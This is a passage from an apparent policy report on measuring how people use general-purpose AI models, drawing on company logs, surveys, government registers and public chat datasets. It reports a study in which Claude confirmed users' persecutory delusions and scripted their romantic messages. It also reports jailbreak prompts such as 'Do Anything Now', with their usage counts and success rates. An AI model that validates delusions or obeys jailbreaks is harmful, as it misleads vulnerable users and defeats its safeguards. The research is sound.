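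A topic can rank first with a small share, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's 5%. But it suggests that an average over all devices can hide the fact that people use a product largely for health advice on one of them. Microsoft has since examined over half a million health conversations from January 2026. Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah mention in *Health Check* that people ask about relatives' conditions as well as their own. Someone asking about a relative may not know the answers to the model's questions, a difficulty the Oxford trial did not test.

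OpenRouter sees requests to many companies' models, but it knows less about each request. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers 100 trillion tokens. The researchers had no access to any text and worked from metadata, such as the time, model and length of each request, plus topic labels for about 0.25% of prompts. A Google classifier assigned those labels using at most the first 1,000 characters, and only for users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount.

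Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by late in the year, although the starting figure is less reliable because OpenRouter began consistent labelling only in May. Among open models, whose parameters anyone can download, roleplay made up about 52% of tokens. This category includes adult content, and Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract such use because their filters are looser. If so, a use that the big providers restrict may shrink in their records because people have moved to other models for it.

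### Why the shares differ

Programming's share of use depends heavily on the unit counted. Programming prompts on OpenRouter were three to four times as long as general ones. If the same ratio holds for whole requests, programming could account for half of all tokens but only 20% to 25% of requests. Counting requests can overstate programming's share when agents are involved, because an agent may make many requests for one task. Suppose 90 people each ask one question, and 10 people each have an agent fix a program, which takes 40 requests. Programming is then 10% of the tasks and 82% of the requests.

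Programming's share of work-related use is roughly three times as large on Claude as on ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues report a wider gap, contrasting their 4.2% for programming on ChatGPT with 33% in an earlier study of Claude, but the Claude study counted only conversations that might involve a work task. Among ChatGPT's work-related messages, technical help of every kind makes up just over 10%. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects who uses Claude. In a survey that Anthropic linked to its spring records, about 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

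Some differences between the companies' figures arise because they categorize uses differently. OpenAI puts only 0.4% of messages under games and role play, but it counts fiction as writing. OpenRouter's roleplay category includes creative dialogue and adult material.

| Source | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | One message per sampled ChatGPT conversation | Business and school plans, API, under-18s, logged-out users, deleted chats |
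| OpenAI Signals | 100,000 ChatGPT messages a month | Organisations' accounts, Codex, under-18s |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Conversations and API requests, matched to tasks | API requests that reach Claude through other companies |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Copilot conversations | Enterprise and school accounts |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens | Requests sent straight to a provider; topics for users who did not opt in |

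None of these sources covers models that people download and run on their own computers. Their figures also cannot be added together to give a complete picture, because they measure use in different units (messages, conversations and tokens).

### What a regulator would still not know

The companies designed most of these categories to study work and the economy, and the categories don't match those in law. Brookings named four uses in hiring. Under OpenAI's scheme, writing an applicant's cover letter, writing a former boss's reference and summarizing interview notes would probably count as writing. The fourth use, rating applicants, has no obvious category. EU law treats rating applicants as high-risk but not writing a cover letter, so a regulator can't tell from the share of messages about writing how much use is high-risk.

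Occupational tasks are finer-grained but have a similar weakness. O\*NET describes what a worker does, while the law usually concerns the effect on somebody else, such as the applicant or the borrower. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where can AI be used?* that many O\*NET tasks also bundle several activities, so it is often unclear which part matters in a given case. They broke the database down into about 16,000 single activities. This would help an analyst distinguish summarising from deciding, but not a decision about a job applicant from one about office furniture, unless someone added that distinction.

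The companies could fix part of this with little effort. Each of OpenAI's categories is defined by a few lines of instructions to a model. A regulator could write its own instructions, for example to check whether the user wants a ranking of job applicants, and a company could run them on the sample it already draws. The results would still be rough, because many of the conversations flagged for a rare use would be false alarms and some legal tests depend on facts outside the conversation. For example, whether New York's hiring law applies depends on how much weight the recruiter gives the ranking, which recruiters rarely tell the chatbot.

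Records also rarely show what the user did next. OpenAI has a model read the two messages after each answer for signs of satisfaction. Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether a conversation succeeded. People who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about five percentage points higher than newer users, or three to four points higher on comparable tasks. Neither measure is a reliable guide to whether the woman with the tight chest got good advice, because she may thank the model for bad advice and log off.

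The published shares are too coarse for many purposes, even as estimates of what people ask. A tester who learns that 29% of messages are requests for practical guidance still has to guess which test questions to write. The separate health figure is more useful, because 5% of such a large total justifies careful tests of health advice, whatever the exact mix of health problems.

### Reading the records for harm

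A company can also search its records for harm directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment.

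Since a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for such harm. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, it rated distortion of reality as severe only if Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information in the conversation. Opus also wrote a short description of each of the more serious cases. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group, so the researchers could find patterns they had not listed in advance, and could do so without reading anybody's chat.

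The most common severe kind was the potential for distorting reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. The combined rate for all three kinds of distortion, including moderate cases, was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% in those about health and wellness, but below 1% in those about software development.

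In one group of summarized conversations, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated ordinary coincidences as proof. In another, people had Claude write romantic messages for them word for word, including when to send them, and came back for the next instruction. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of an action the user would not have endorsed in 0.018%.

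These last two rates are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues point out, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to go back and report it. The screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations. For privacy reasons, the researchers could look at only one conversation at a time, so a delusion that developed over three months of daily chats would appear as ninety separate conversations, each perhaps only mildly worrying.

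The severe rate of 0.076% could also be too high. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. If the model wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of its severe ratings would be mistakes.

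Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality. This assumes that the chatbot behaves like Claude and has similar users. About 40% of the Claude conversations in the study were about software, where the problem is rare, so a service with less coding and more personal advice could easily have a higher rate.

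In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up than average. A regulator that accepted user satisfaction as evidence of safety would therefore count some of these conversations in a chatbot's favor. Such conversations became more common in this data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers do not claim to know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed over that time.

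Despite these weaknesses, the study is closer to what a regulator needs than any table of topics, because it started from a definition of harm and found where that harm is concentrated. A health regulator could request a similar search, for example for conversations in which someone described a warning sign of a heart attack and the model did not mention emergency care. This would find bad answers even if the regulator didn't know what the patients did afterwards, though doctors would have to check a sample.

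### Who decides what to publish

All of this evidence depends on what companies choose to release. Axios published the health figures on 5 January 2026 from a report that OpenAI had given it exclusively, two days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. TechTarget's *Patients send 2M messages to ChatGPT. How can docs respond?* warned that the report "can be considered product marketing". The timing doesn't make the numbers wrong, but OpenAI published a health share when it had a health product to sell, and its regular data releases still do not include one.

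A company's choice of questions can also create a flattering impression, even if every figure is accurate. OpenAI (2026) presented Signals as a way to give policymakers reliable evidence in place of anecdotes. Its questions were who uses AI, where adoption is growing and what people use it for, especially in work and learning. These are reasonable questions, but none of them is about harm.

Companies can reply that other sources of data are worse. Surveys depend on what people remember and admit, and public collections of conversations come from volunteers. Only the provider has a random sample of what people actually typed. OpenRouter is a partial exception because it sees traffic to many providers, but its customers aren't typical and it has its own commercial interests. Companies also sometimes publish unwelcome results. The disempowerment study describes Claude encouraging people's delusions,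 and two of its four authors worked at Anthropic.

The reply is a good reason to use the records, but not to let the companies alone decide what to look for. A regulator cannot tell how many similar studies a company ran and did not release, and a company can stop publishing whenever the results become awkward. OpenAI has published its classifier's instructions and the labels it gave to 100,000 public WildChat messages, so anyone can check how it sorts messages. But outsiders cannot check how OpenAI chose its sample, or use the records to answer questions that OpenAI did not ask.

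Privacy is an obstacle to handing over conversations, but OpenAI worked around it in its own study. When the researchers linked usage to people's occupations, the outside partner approved each query in advance, and neither side could see the other's individual records. A health or employment agency could question a provider's data in much the same way and receive only totals. OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily, for a study it wanted to publish. Providers probably would not accept an agency's questions about harm unless the law required them to.

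## Surveys, public registers and independent collections of conversations

A regulator that cannot inspect a provider's records can still learn a good deal about how AI models are used from other sources. Surveys count people instead of messages, and one person's answers can cover every chatbot they use. Public registers list the uses an organisation has officially adopted and the purpose of each. Researchers have also published millions of real conversations, so outsiders can read what people typed instead of relying on how a company labels it.

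### How many people have an AI companion?

In November 2026 the polling firm Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey about young people's friendships. They questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to *Исследование* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Век. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% to get advice and 33% as a companion.

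In the United States, Canada and Britain, 20% of respondents used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Among those with an AI friend, almost half of Australians rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of Poles did. People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI makes people lonelier, or something else explains both.

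Other surveys give very different figures. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* covers Americans aged 13 to 17. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for some kind of companionship in the previous six months. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, which found that a little over a third of young people had one. CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that 42.8% of respondents used AI for emotional support or personal problems at least once a week.

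Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions. A teenager who tried a companion app once has "used" one, and an adult who complains to ChatGPT about a boss may be looking for emotional support without thinking of ChatGPT as a companion. But CIP's figure for weekly use is higher than the other survey's figure for any use in six months, when it should be lower. The choice of respondents may explain this. CIP surveyed about 1,058 people in 70 countries, an average of 15 per country, which is too few to estimate use in any particular country.

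Young people also use AI mainly for learning and research, rather than companionship. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* surveyed nearly 2,850 teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States and found this in all three countries.

### A third of the people, 2% of the messages

Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT. In a separate survey, a third of young people said they had used AI as a companion. These findings can both be right, because the 1.9% is a share of messages, not of people.

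Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 100 messages, and 33 of them each use it as a companion in six of those messages. Then 33% of the people use the chatbot as a companion, but only 198 of the 10,000 messages, or about 2%, are for that use. The rest are about homework, recipes and work.

The 2% would also fit a very different group. If two people used the chatbot almost entirely for company, sending 99 companion messages each, and nobody else sent any, the total would again be 198. A regulator worried about dependence would want to know which case is closer to the truth, but can't tell from OpenAI's published share because the researchers did not report how companion messages were spread across users. A survey of how often people turn to AI for company would help, though people are bad at counting their own messages.

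The real figures also differ in ways the example leaves out. OpenAI's study excluded users who gave an age under 18, while Gallup's respondents were as young as 15. OpenAI's category also differs from companionship. Somebody who chats with ChatGPT about football every evening because nobody else is around may feel that it is a friend, but a classifier would probably label the messages as something else. Companion apps such as Replika do not appear in ChatGPT's records, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found people forming these bonds with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

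### Health questions and hidden use at work

The percentage for health depends heavily on who answers. OpenAI's finding that 55% had used AI to check or explore symptoms covers only US adults who had recently used AI to manage their health. That would be about 17% of all adults if 30% had used AI for their health, and 33% if 60% had. Gallup's 68% for advice is too broad, because it covers advice of every kind.

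Pollsters can at least ask people what they did next. They could ask the woman with the tight chest whether she went to hospital and what the doctors found. But they would not reach anyone who waited too long and died, so even a careful survey would miss some of the worst outcomes.

Surveys of workers are also the most direct way to find AI use that an employer does not know about. *What AI's workplace adoption means for government agencies* (Breeden, 2026) discusses US Census data on how workers use AI in their jobs. If a recruiter pastes résumés into a personal AI account at home, the employer has no record of it and will leave it out of a questionnaire about AI. The provider may be unable to distinguish it from consumer use. The recruiter could report it, but has a reason not to if company policy forbids it.

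Survey researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people do something they may not want to admit. They give half the respondents a list of four ordinary activities and ask only how many apply. The other half get the same list plus "used AI at work without telling my employer". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% have done it, and nobody has had to admit anything. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 1,000 people in each half, it could easily be off by nine percentage points in either direction.

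Surveys have much the same problem with rare uses as random samples of messages do. If one person in a thousand used AI for something unusual, a survey the size of Gallup's would include about 16 of them. If 1% of the other respondents reported that use carelessly or as a joke, they would add 159 false reports.

### What the US government lists

A register records uses that an organisation has decided on, so each entry comes with a purpose. The largest example in the United States is the federal inventory of AI uses. President Trump ordered it in 2020, and Congress later wrote it into law. Agencies listed about 700 uses for 2023. They listed 3,611 for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

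Estimates of the inventory's growth since 2024 differ because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive reports an increase of 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%. Government Executive used an early 2024 total of 1,757, but an updated list reached 2,133, as FedScoop reported separately.

Some of the growth also comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the overall increase over the revised total. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much, but that it now listed research projects it had previously left out. Entries can also disappear. The FBI listed its use of Amazon's image-recognition software in 2023, but the Justice Department's 2024 inventory did not include it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of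 AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) attributes the growth partly to clearer instructions and partly to real expansion, which seems right, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

Most entries do not concern general-purpose models either. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined 11 agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Their entries for generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, but that was only a quarter of all their entries.

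The White House budget office (OMB), which runs the inventory, sets out what an entry must contain in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies describe the problem the AI is meant to solve, its expected benefits and its outputs. They also state whether it is in testing or full use, who supplied it, what data was used to train or evaluate it, and whether it handles personal information. OMB does not ask which model is inside the product or how often staff use it.

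The best entries give a regulator information that usage records lack. For example, *Cursory Analysis of LLMs in the US Gov July 2025* (2025) highlights an entry from the health department, which uses commercial language models to organise and prioritise notices of concern. From this short description, a tester can see what to check, such as whether the model gives an urgent notice low priority.

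Agencies must give more detail about "high-impact" uses that are fully deployed, including any testing, monitoring and appeals process. Brookings found that over 85% of these entries lacked some of the required information. The definition of "high-impact" has also narrowed. Under the Biden administration, the stricter rules applied if AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, but now AI must be the "principal basis" for it. Among the uses that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, agencies had downgraded 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, they argued that the AI was not the principal basis. As with New York's hiring law, the label depends on how much weight an official gives the output, which the public cannot check.

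### One line for a general assistant

The inventory includes general assistants, but its information on them is not very useful because agencies can report 20 widespread uses of common commercial software collectively. OMB considers it impractical to require a separate entry for every use. The 20 include writing first drafts, summarising long reports and generating code, which are among the main things people do with a general-purpose model.

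The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft's M365 Copilot under "Generating first drafts of documents, briefing, or communication materials using AI" and estimates between 1 and 100 users. A reader cannot tell from this whether those users draft press releases or rulings in trade disputes.

Suppose a benefits officer asks Copilot to draft a letter refusing a claim. If the AI's view were the principal basis for the refusal, the agency would have to list the use separately. But the officer may think of it as help with a letter, and the agency's technology staff may never hear about it. The collective entry would look the same whether or not the refusal was based mainly on the AI's view.

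A report that AI is not used for a task is also weaker evidence than it seems. In OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), the small agency, which hears workplace-safety disputes, reports that it does not use AI for first drafts or summaries. That is presumably true of the tools it has approved, but it does not rule out an employee using a personal ChatGPT account for these tasks.

This matters because general assistants are now common in government offices. FedScoop reports that, according to an OMB official, more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and Brookings notes that it does not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency.

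### Free chat in exchange for the transcript

OpenAI could check its classifier on WildChat because the people who used the service had agreed to let others read their conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected the conversations by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, without an account. Users first had to accept terms on data collection, then click again to agree that their data "may be published or shared". Between April 2023 and May 2024, the service collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. The researchers automatically removed names, phone numbers and other personal details, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that later studies still found sensitive information in the data.

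Researchers have built other collections in quite different ways. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes several of them:

| Collection | Where the conversations come from | Period |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A million conversations on a demonstration site and a site for comparing models | April to August 2023 |
| Arena Human Preference 140K | Users comparing models and choosing the better answer | April to July 2025 |
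| WildChat-4.8M | The continued WildChat service | To July 2025 |
| ShareChat | Conversations that users shared through public links | April 2023 to October 2025 |

The public version of WildChat-4.8M has only about 3.2 million conversations because the researchers filtered out toxic ones. The filtering is understandable, but it removes many of the conversations a safety regulator would most want to see.

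*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these collections built from several companies' own consumer chatbots. It contains 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The mix is very uneven. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that in a version with 129,584 conversations, 94,086 came from ChatGPT and 911 from Claude. People also choose what to share, and they are more likely to post a funny or impressive answer than a conversation about their debts.

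There is much less public data on companion apps. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used 553 transcripts that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated. After removing very short conversations and roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity, the researchers had 145 left.

### Who used WildChat

Zhao and colleagues expected people who work in computing to be overrepresented among their users, because those are the people who visit Hugging Face. Links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and anonymity probably attracted people who wanted to write things they would not put their names to. Russia accounted for 16% of the conversations and China for 10%, perhaps partly because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in either country.

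In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured how unusual WildChat's users were by comparing those in WildChat-4.8M with about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active ones. By the end of each period studied, simple factual look-ups made up 49% of Copilot conversations but 17% of WildChat's, while generating text made up 12% on Copilot and 55% on WildChat. They also found huge numbers of WildChat prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation, which appeared to come from software using the free service. They excluded all data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this traffic.

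So WildChat is a poor source for estimating the share of each use, p(u) in the earlier formula. A tester who copied its proportions would write far too many creative-writing questions. The public collections also differ from one another. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat, and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over six months, and that most of the change in the overall mix of uses came from new users who behaved differently. Chatterji and colleagues found nearly the reverse on ChatGPT, where existing users drove most of the shift away from work. They studied a different product and a later period, and measured a different kind of change, so both findings may be right. Still, the Copilot study is a reason to be less confident that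 existing users will gradually discover new uses.

### What the transcripts showed that benchmarks left out

Most benchmark questions are complete, tidy and in one language, but WildChat users often left out facts the model needed, mixed Chinese with English or changed the subject without warning. One user asked "is it wrong to feel depressed?" and, in the next message, requested code for a web page. A test of emotional support that stopped after one answer would not cover this change of subject, and a classifier that sampled only the second message would label the conversation as programming.

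The transcripts also showed how people got round safety rules. Many used jailbreaks, which are prompts copied from the internet that instruct a model to ignore its restrictions. Zhao and colleagues tracked seven of them. The "Do Anything Now" prompt appeared 2,337 times but worked in only 16% of cases, while the most effective of the seven worked in 71%. They counted a jailbreak as successful if an automatic filter flagged the answer, which is a crude measure, and the models are long out of date. The pattern is still useful to testers, because a few widely shared prompts accounted for thousands of attempts.

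At least one of two filters flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues read samples of the messages that only one filter had flagged and found that most were toxic. A provider that relied on a single filter would therefore have missed a large share of the toxic messages, and outsiders could discover this only because they had the text.

Outsiders can also reuse the same conversations to answer new questions. *AI Fiction in the Wild* examined how people write stories with ChatGPT. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat to study where the AI had failed. Zhao and colleagues planned one such reuse from the start and set aside 14,743 conversations for WildBench, a benchmark made from real users' requests. Such tests should have a smaller transfer gap than exam questions, at least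 for people like WildChat's users. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that these tests may not carry over to the average person.

### Uses that none of these sources reach

Someone planning a crime is unlikely to disclose it in a survey and has good reason to avoid a chatbot that publishes its transcripts. WildChat's toxic messages are weak evidence about such people, because the writers had all agreed to publication and nearly 89% of the messages that OpenAI's filter flagged were in its sexual category. A careful criminal could also split a project into innocent-looking questions and spread them over several services, so that even a provider's full records would show nothing suspicious.

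A survey could cover models that people run on their own computers, but these users are few, and the ones a regulator worries about have good reason to lie. Download counts are not much better, because one download might sit unused on a hobbyist's laptop or run a service with a million customers.

Some people use a general-purpose model without knowing it. A bank's customer may type into a help window and later tell a pollster, honestly, that they never use AI. The model's provider sees only requests from the bank or its software supplier. The federal inventory should capture such uses better, since OMB requires agencies to include AI embedded in other products. But Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) explains that the government's rules for buying AI exclude AI embedded in common commercial software that has substantial other functions. An agency may therefore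 have to list a feature that nobody examined when the agency bought the software, without being able to name the model behind it.

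## Proposals for regulating without knowing the use

Even combined, company records, surveys and registers do not give a regulator a full list of what people do with general-purpose models. Some proposals are meant to work without such a list, by regulating how companies operate or what they must tell each other. Others would require someone to compile one.

### Rules about how a company manages risk

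*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. No single rule covers knives. Airports ban them from cabins, hospitals count them after an operation, and criminal law deals with stabbings. To write a fixed technical standard for a model, a regulator would have to foresee its uses and know which designs are safe, but even developers are often surprised by what their models can do.

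More flexible rules also have weaknesses. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the company, but someone has to define and measure that result. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a model that takes orders in a restaurant. A standard for accurate orders would not help when a customer asks the same model about a life-threatening allergy. If the law instead requires companies to publish test results, they can learn to score well without reducing the harm. Under liability rules, the regulator does not have to predict anything, but the rules apply only after an injury, and the victim may have to work out whether the developer, the firm that adapted the model or the user was at fault.

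Coglianese and Crum favour management-based regulation. The developer must write a plan for identifying and monitoring risks across the broad range of likely uses, follow it, and revise it as new problems appear. Government or outside auditors check the plan and whether the developer follows it. The regulator does not need to know much about how the model will be used, because the developer has to find that out.

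A company's plan can be thorough and still miss an important harm. The EU already requires a similar plan for the most powerful models, but hiring bias is not among the four risks that its voluntary code requires companies to cover, so a complete plan may not mention résumés. To address this, Coglianese and Crum propose a vigilant regulator with skilled staff, regular audits and ways for users to report faults. They warn that managers' efforts may slip if regulators stop paying attention. They say the approach has worked in other fields with varied risks, but there is little evidence yet from AI, where the EU could not enforce its version until August 2026.

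### Passing on information, or the model itself

Even a provider that plans well cannot account for details that only its customer knows. Open Future's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a position paper from late 2022, gives an example from hiring. A company fine-tunes a model on past writing samples, then uses it through an API to summarise samples from new applicants. The company cannot document the model's design or original training data. The provider cannot test the summaries properly, because it doesn't know how the company will use them and has never seen the fine-tuning data. The paper proposes that the provider manage risks in the model and give the company what it needs to comply, while the company tests the finished tool in nearly real conditions and supervises its use. The final EU law adopted part of this division.

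*To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler 2022) proposes that a developer selling a model for hiring, medicine, education or finance should have to give the buyer the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then test the model without limit, attack it with other models or remove parts of it. Access through an API allows much less of this, and API fees based on the amount of data discourage routine testing. In return, the buyer would take full responsibility, so the regulator would deal with one company. The developer would need to know only the broad category of use, which the buyer could declare.

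Developers would lose ongoing fees and some control of their intellectual property. Engler thinks the stakes are too high for that to justify refusing. He concedes that his proposal would probably make misuse such as deepfakes mildly worse, but argues that no rule for models can prevent it. That argument was stronger in 2022, when his examples were GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The EU now requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them against theft, which would be much harder if every recruitment vendor had a copy on its servers. The developer would also lose its logs and the ability to fix a flaw for every customer at once.

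Firms can already get most of what Engler wanted from downloadable models, but not the staff or computing power to test those models. The FDA's idea of a confidential file that only the regulator can read would avoid spreading copies, but the product's maker would learn less.

### Duties for firms that modify a model

A firm that fine-tunes a model can undo the developer's safety work, sometimes by accident. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. There are many such firms. The number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by late that year.

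Williams and colleagues compare three ways to regulate firms that modify another company's AI model. A government could regulate these firms directly and act against dangerous modifications, but it would have to supervise many small firms, many of which cannot inspect the model's internals. It could instead make the original developer guard against risky modifications, for example by checking customers' identities or restricting fine-tuning. That would put the duty on fewer and richer companies, but they might respond by banning useful modifications or watching customers closely, and most such controls fail once anyone can download the model. Or it could rely on voluntary guidance and negligence law, which is cheap but leaves victims to prove what went wrong inside a model they cannot examine.

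Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, adding duties for original developers, and regulating downstream firms only if monitoring shows enough harm from modified models. Even then, the rules would cover only firms that had modified an already regulated model and had either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to believe that they might have created an unacceptable risk. Those firms would have to register and show that they had kept the risk acceptable. So far, Williams and colleagues have found verifiable cases of harm "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to trace an injury to a modification.

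One proposal would treat the computation used in a modification as one warning sign among several. This seems wiser than relying heavily on the EU's threshold of one-third of the original training computation. In a study the proposal cites, most of the techniques tested for improving a finished model raised benchmark scores more than using five times as much training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. A firm could therefore make a model much more capable while staying far below the EU's threshold.

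Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose that the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and that the firm that modified it test its own version in the intended setting. No one would need to know every use, since each firm would test only its own. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can run a harmful prompt on both versions to see whether the modification caused the fault. Small firms would get simpler compliance options but would remain liable for harm.

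Neither proposal would place many duties on ordinary users, such as an employer with a chat subscription. Williams and colleagues exclude firms that use a model as it is, and Hacker and Holweg leave the duties mainly with the original provider when a customer changes only the prompt.

### Can a general-purpose model have a purpose?

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes that developers be allowed to train a model, and anyone to use it or pass it on, only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. European data-protection law already restricts personal data in this way, but the restriction no longer applies once the data are anonymous. In the paper's hypothetical example, hospital researchers train a model to detect psychiatric illness from the voices of volunteer patients, and an insurer then obtains the model and runs it on people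 who phone for a policy. heise online's *AI models* mentions a real company that offers software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

The rule is easy to apply to the hospital's model without usage statistics, because screening insurance customers is plainly outside psychiatric care. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. People wrote the text in its training data for many reasons, from selling cars to arguing about football, so a strict reading would prohibit most such models. If the developer could choose the purpose, it could choose one as broad as "answering questions and producing text", which would exclude almost nothing.

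Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier apply their proposal to general-purpose and open models. Before training, the developer would assess possible later uses, including unintended ones. If any were high-risk, the developer would register the model in a public database. For an open model, an authority would then decide whether the developer could publish it or had to keep it on its own servers and give access only to suitable customers.

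This procedure could work for a general-purpose model, but nearly every such model would have to register, and the assessment requires foresight that developers lack. In practice, the purpose limit would become a register with a list of forbidden uses. Even that would conflict with how companies sell these products. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers explicitly advertise their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

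Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier have a good reason to want early regulation. Someone with a model that can assess anyone's mental health has power over people who may never learn they were assessed, so waiting for victims to complain is a poor safeguard. But they call the existing purpose rule in data protection law "rather toothless", partly because companies decide for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. An authority would have even more trouble checking what a model is used for if anyone can download it.

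### Making somebody report the uses

Brookings set out three ways to learn how AI is used. Governments could require firms to report their uses. A 2023 Senate bill would have required financial firms to report the tasks that AI most often assisted with or completed. This requirement could extend to other regulated industries, but it would miss private individuals. Independent researchers could interview or survey those people, though some would hide embarrassing or malicious uses. AI companies could analyse their own logs, which give the broadest view of use, but they have commercial reasons to keep the results to themselves.

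*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, gives an example of why policymakers need information about how people use AI. After tests found chatbots giving false information about US elections, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions. Without knowing how many people asked and what they wanted, nobody could tell whether the block mainly prevented misinformation or made it harder for voters to inform themselves.

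Nicholas also suggests letting users donate their own chats, which secures their consent, but the volunteers are not typical users. Companies could instead publish totals or give researchers controlled access to logs. Companies' worries about trade secrets are reasonable for raw text. Researchers at Berkeley spent about $300 training a Llama model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and reported that it reached roughly 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. The worry is much less reasonable for totals. Nicholas's complaint that companies disclosed almost nothing is out of date, but companies still choose what their voluntary releases cover.

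Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, list figures that governments could ask for, including use by industry and the intended use of a request, such as CV screening or therapy. They point out that Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies and can compel businesses to answer surveys. There is therefore a precedent for drawing official statistics from private firms' data, although payments are much easier to classify than conversations.

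A provider's report on its own chatbot would cover only part of the market. The Center for American Progress (2024), a Washington think tank, expected the vast majority of use to come through other companies' products. It wanted developers to enforce their usage policies on those companies and be open about how they do it.

### What a useful report would contain

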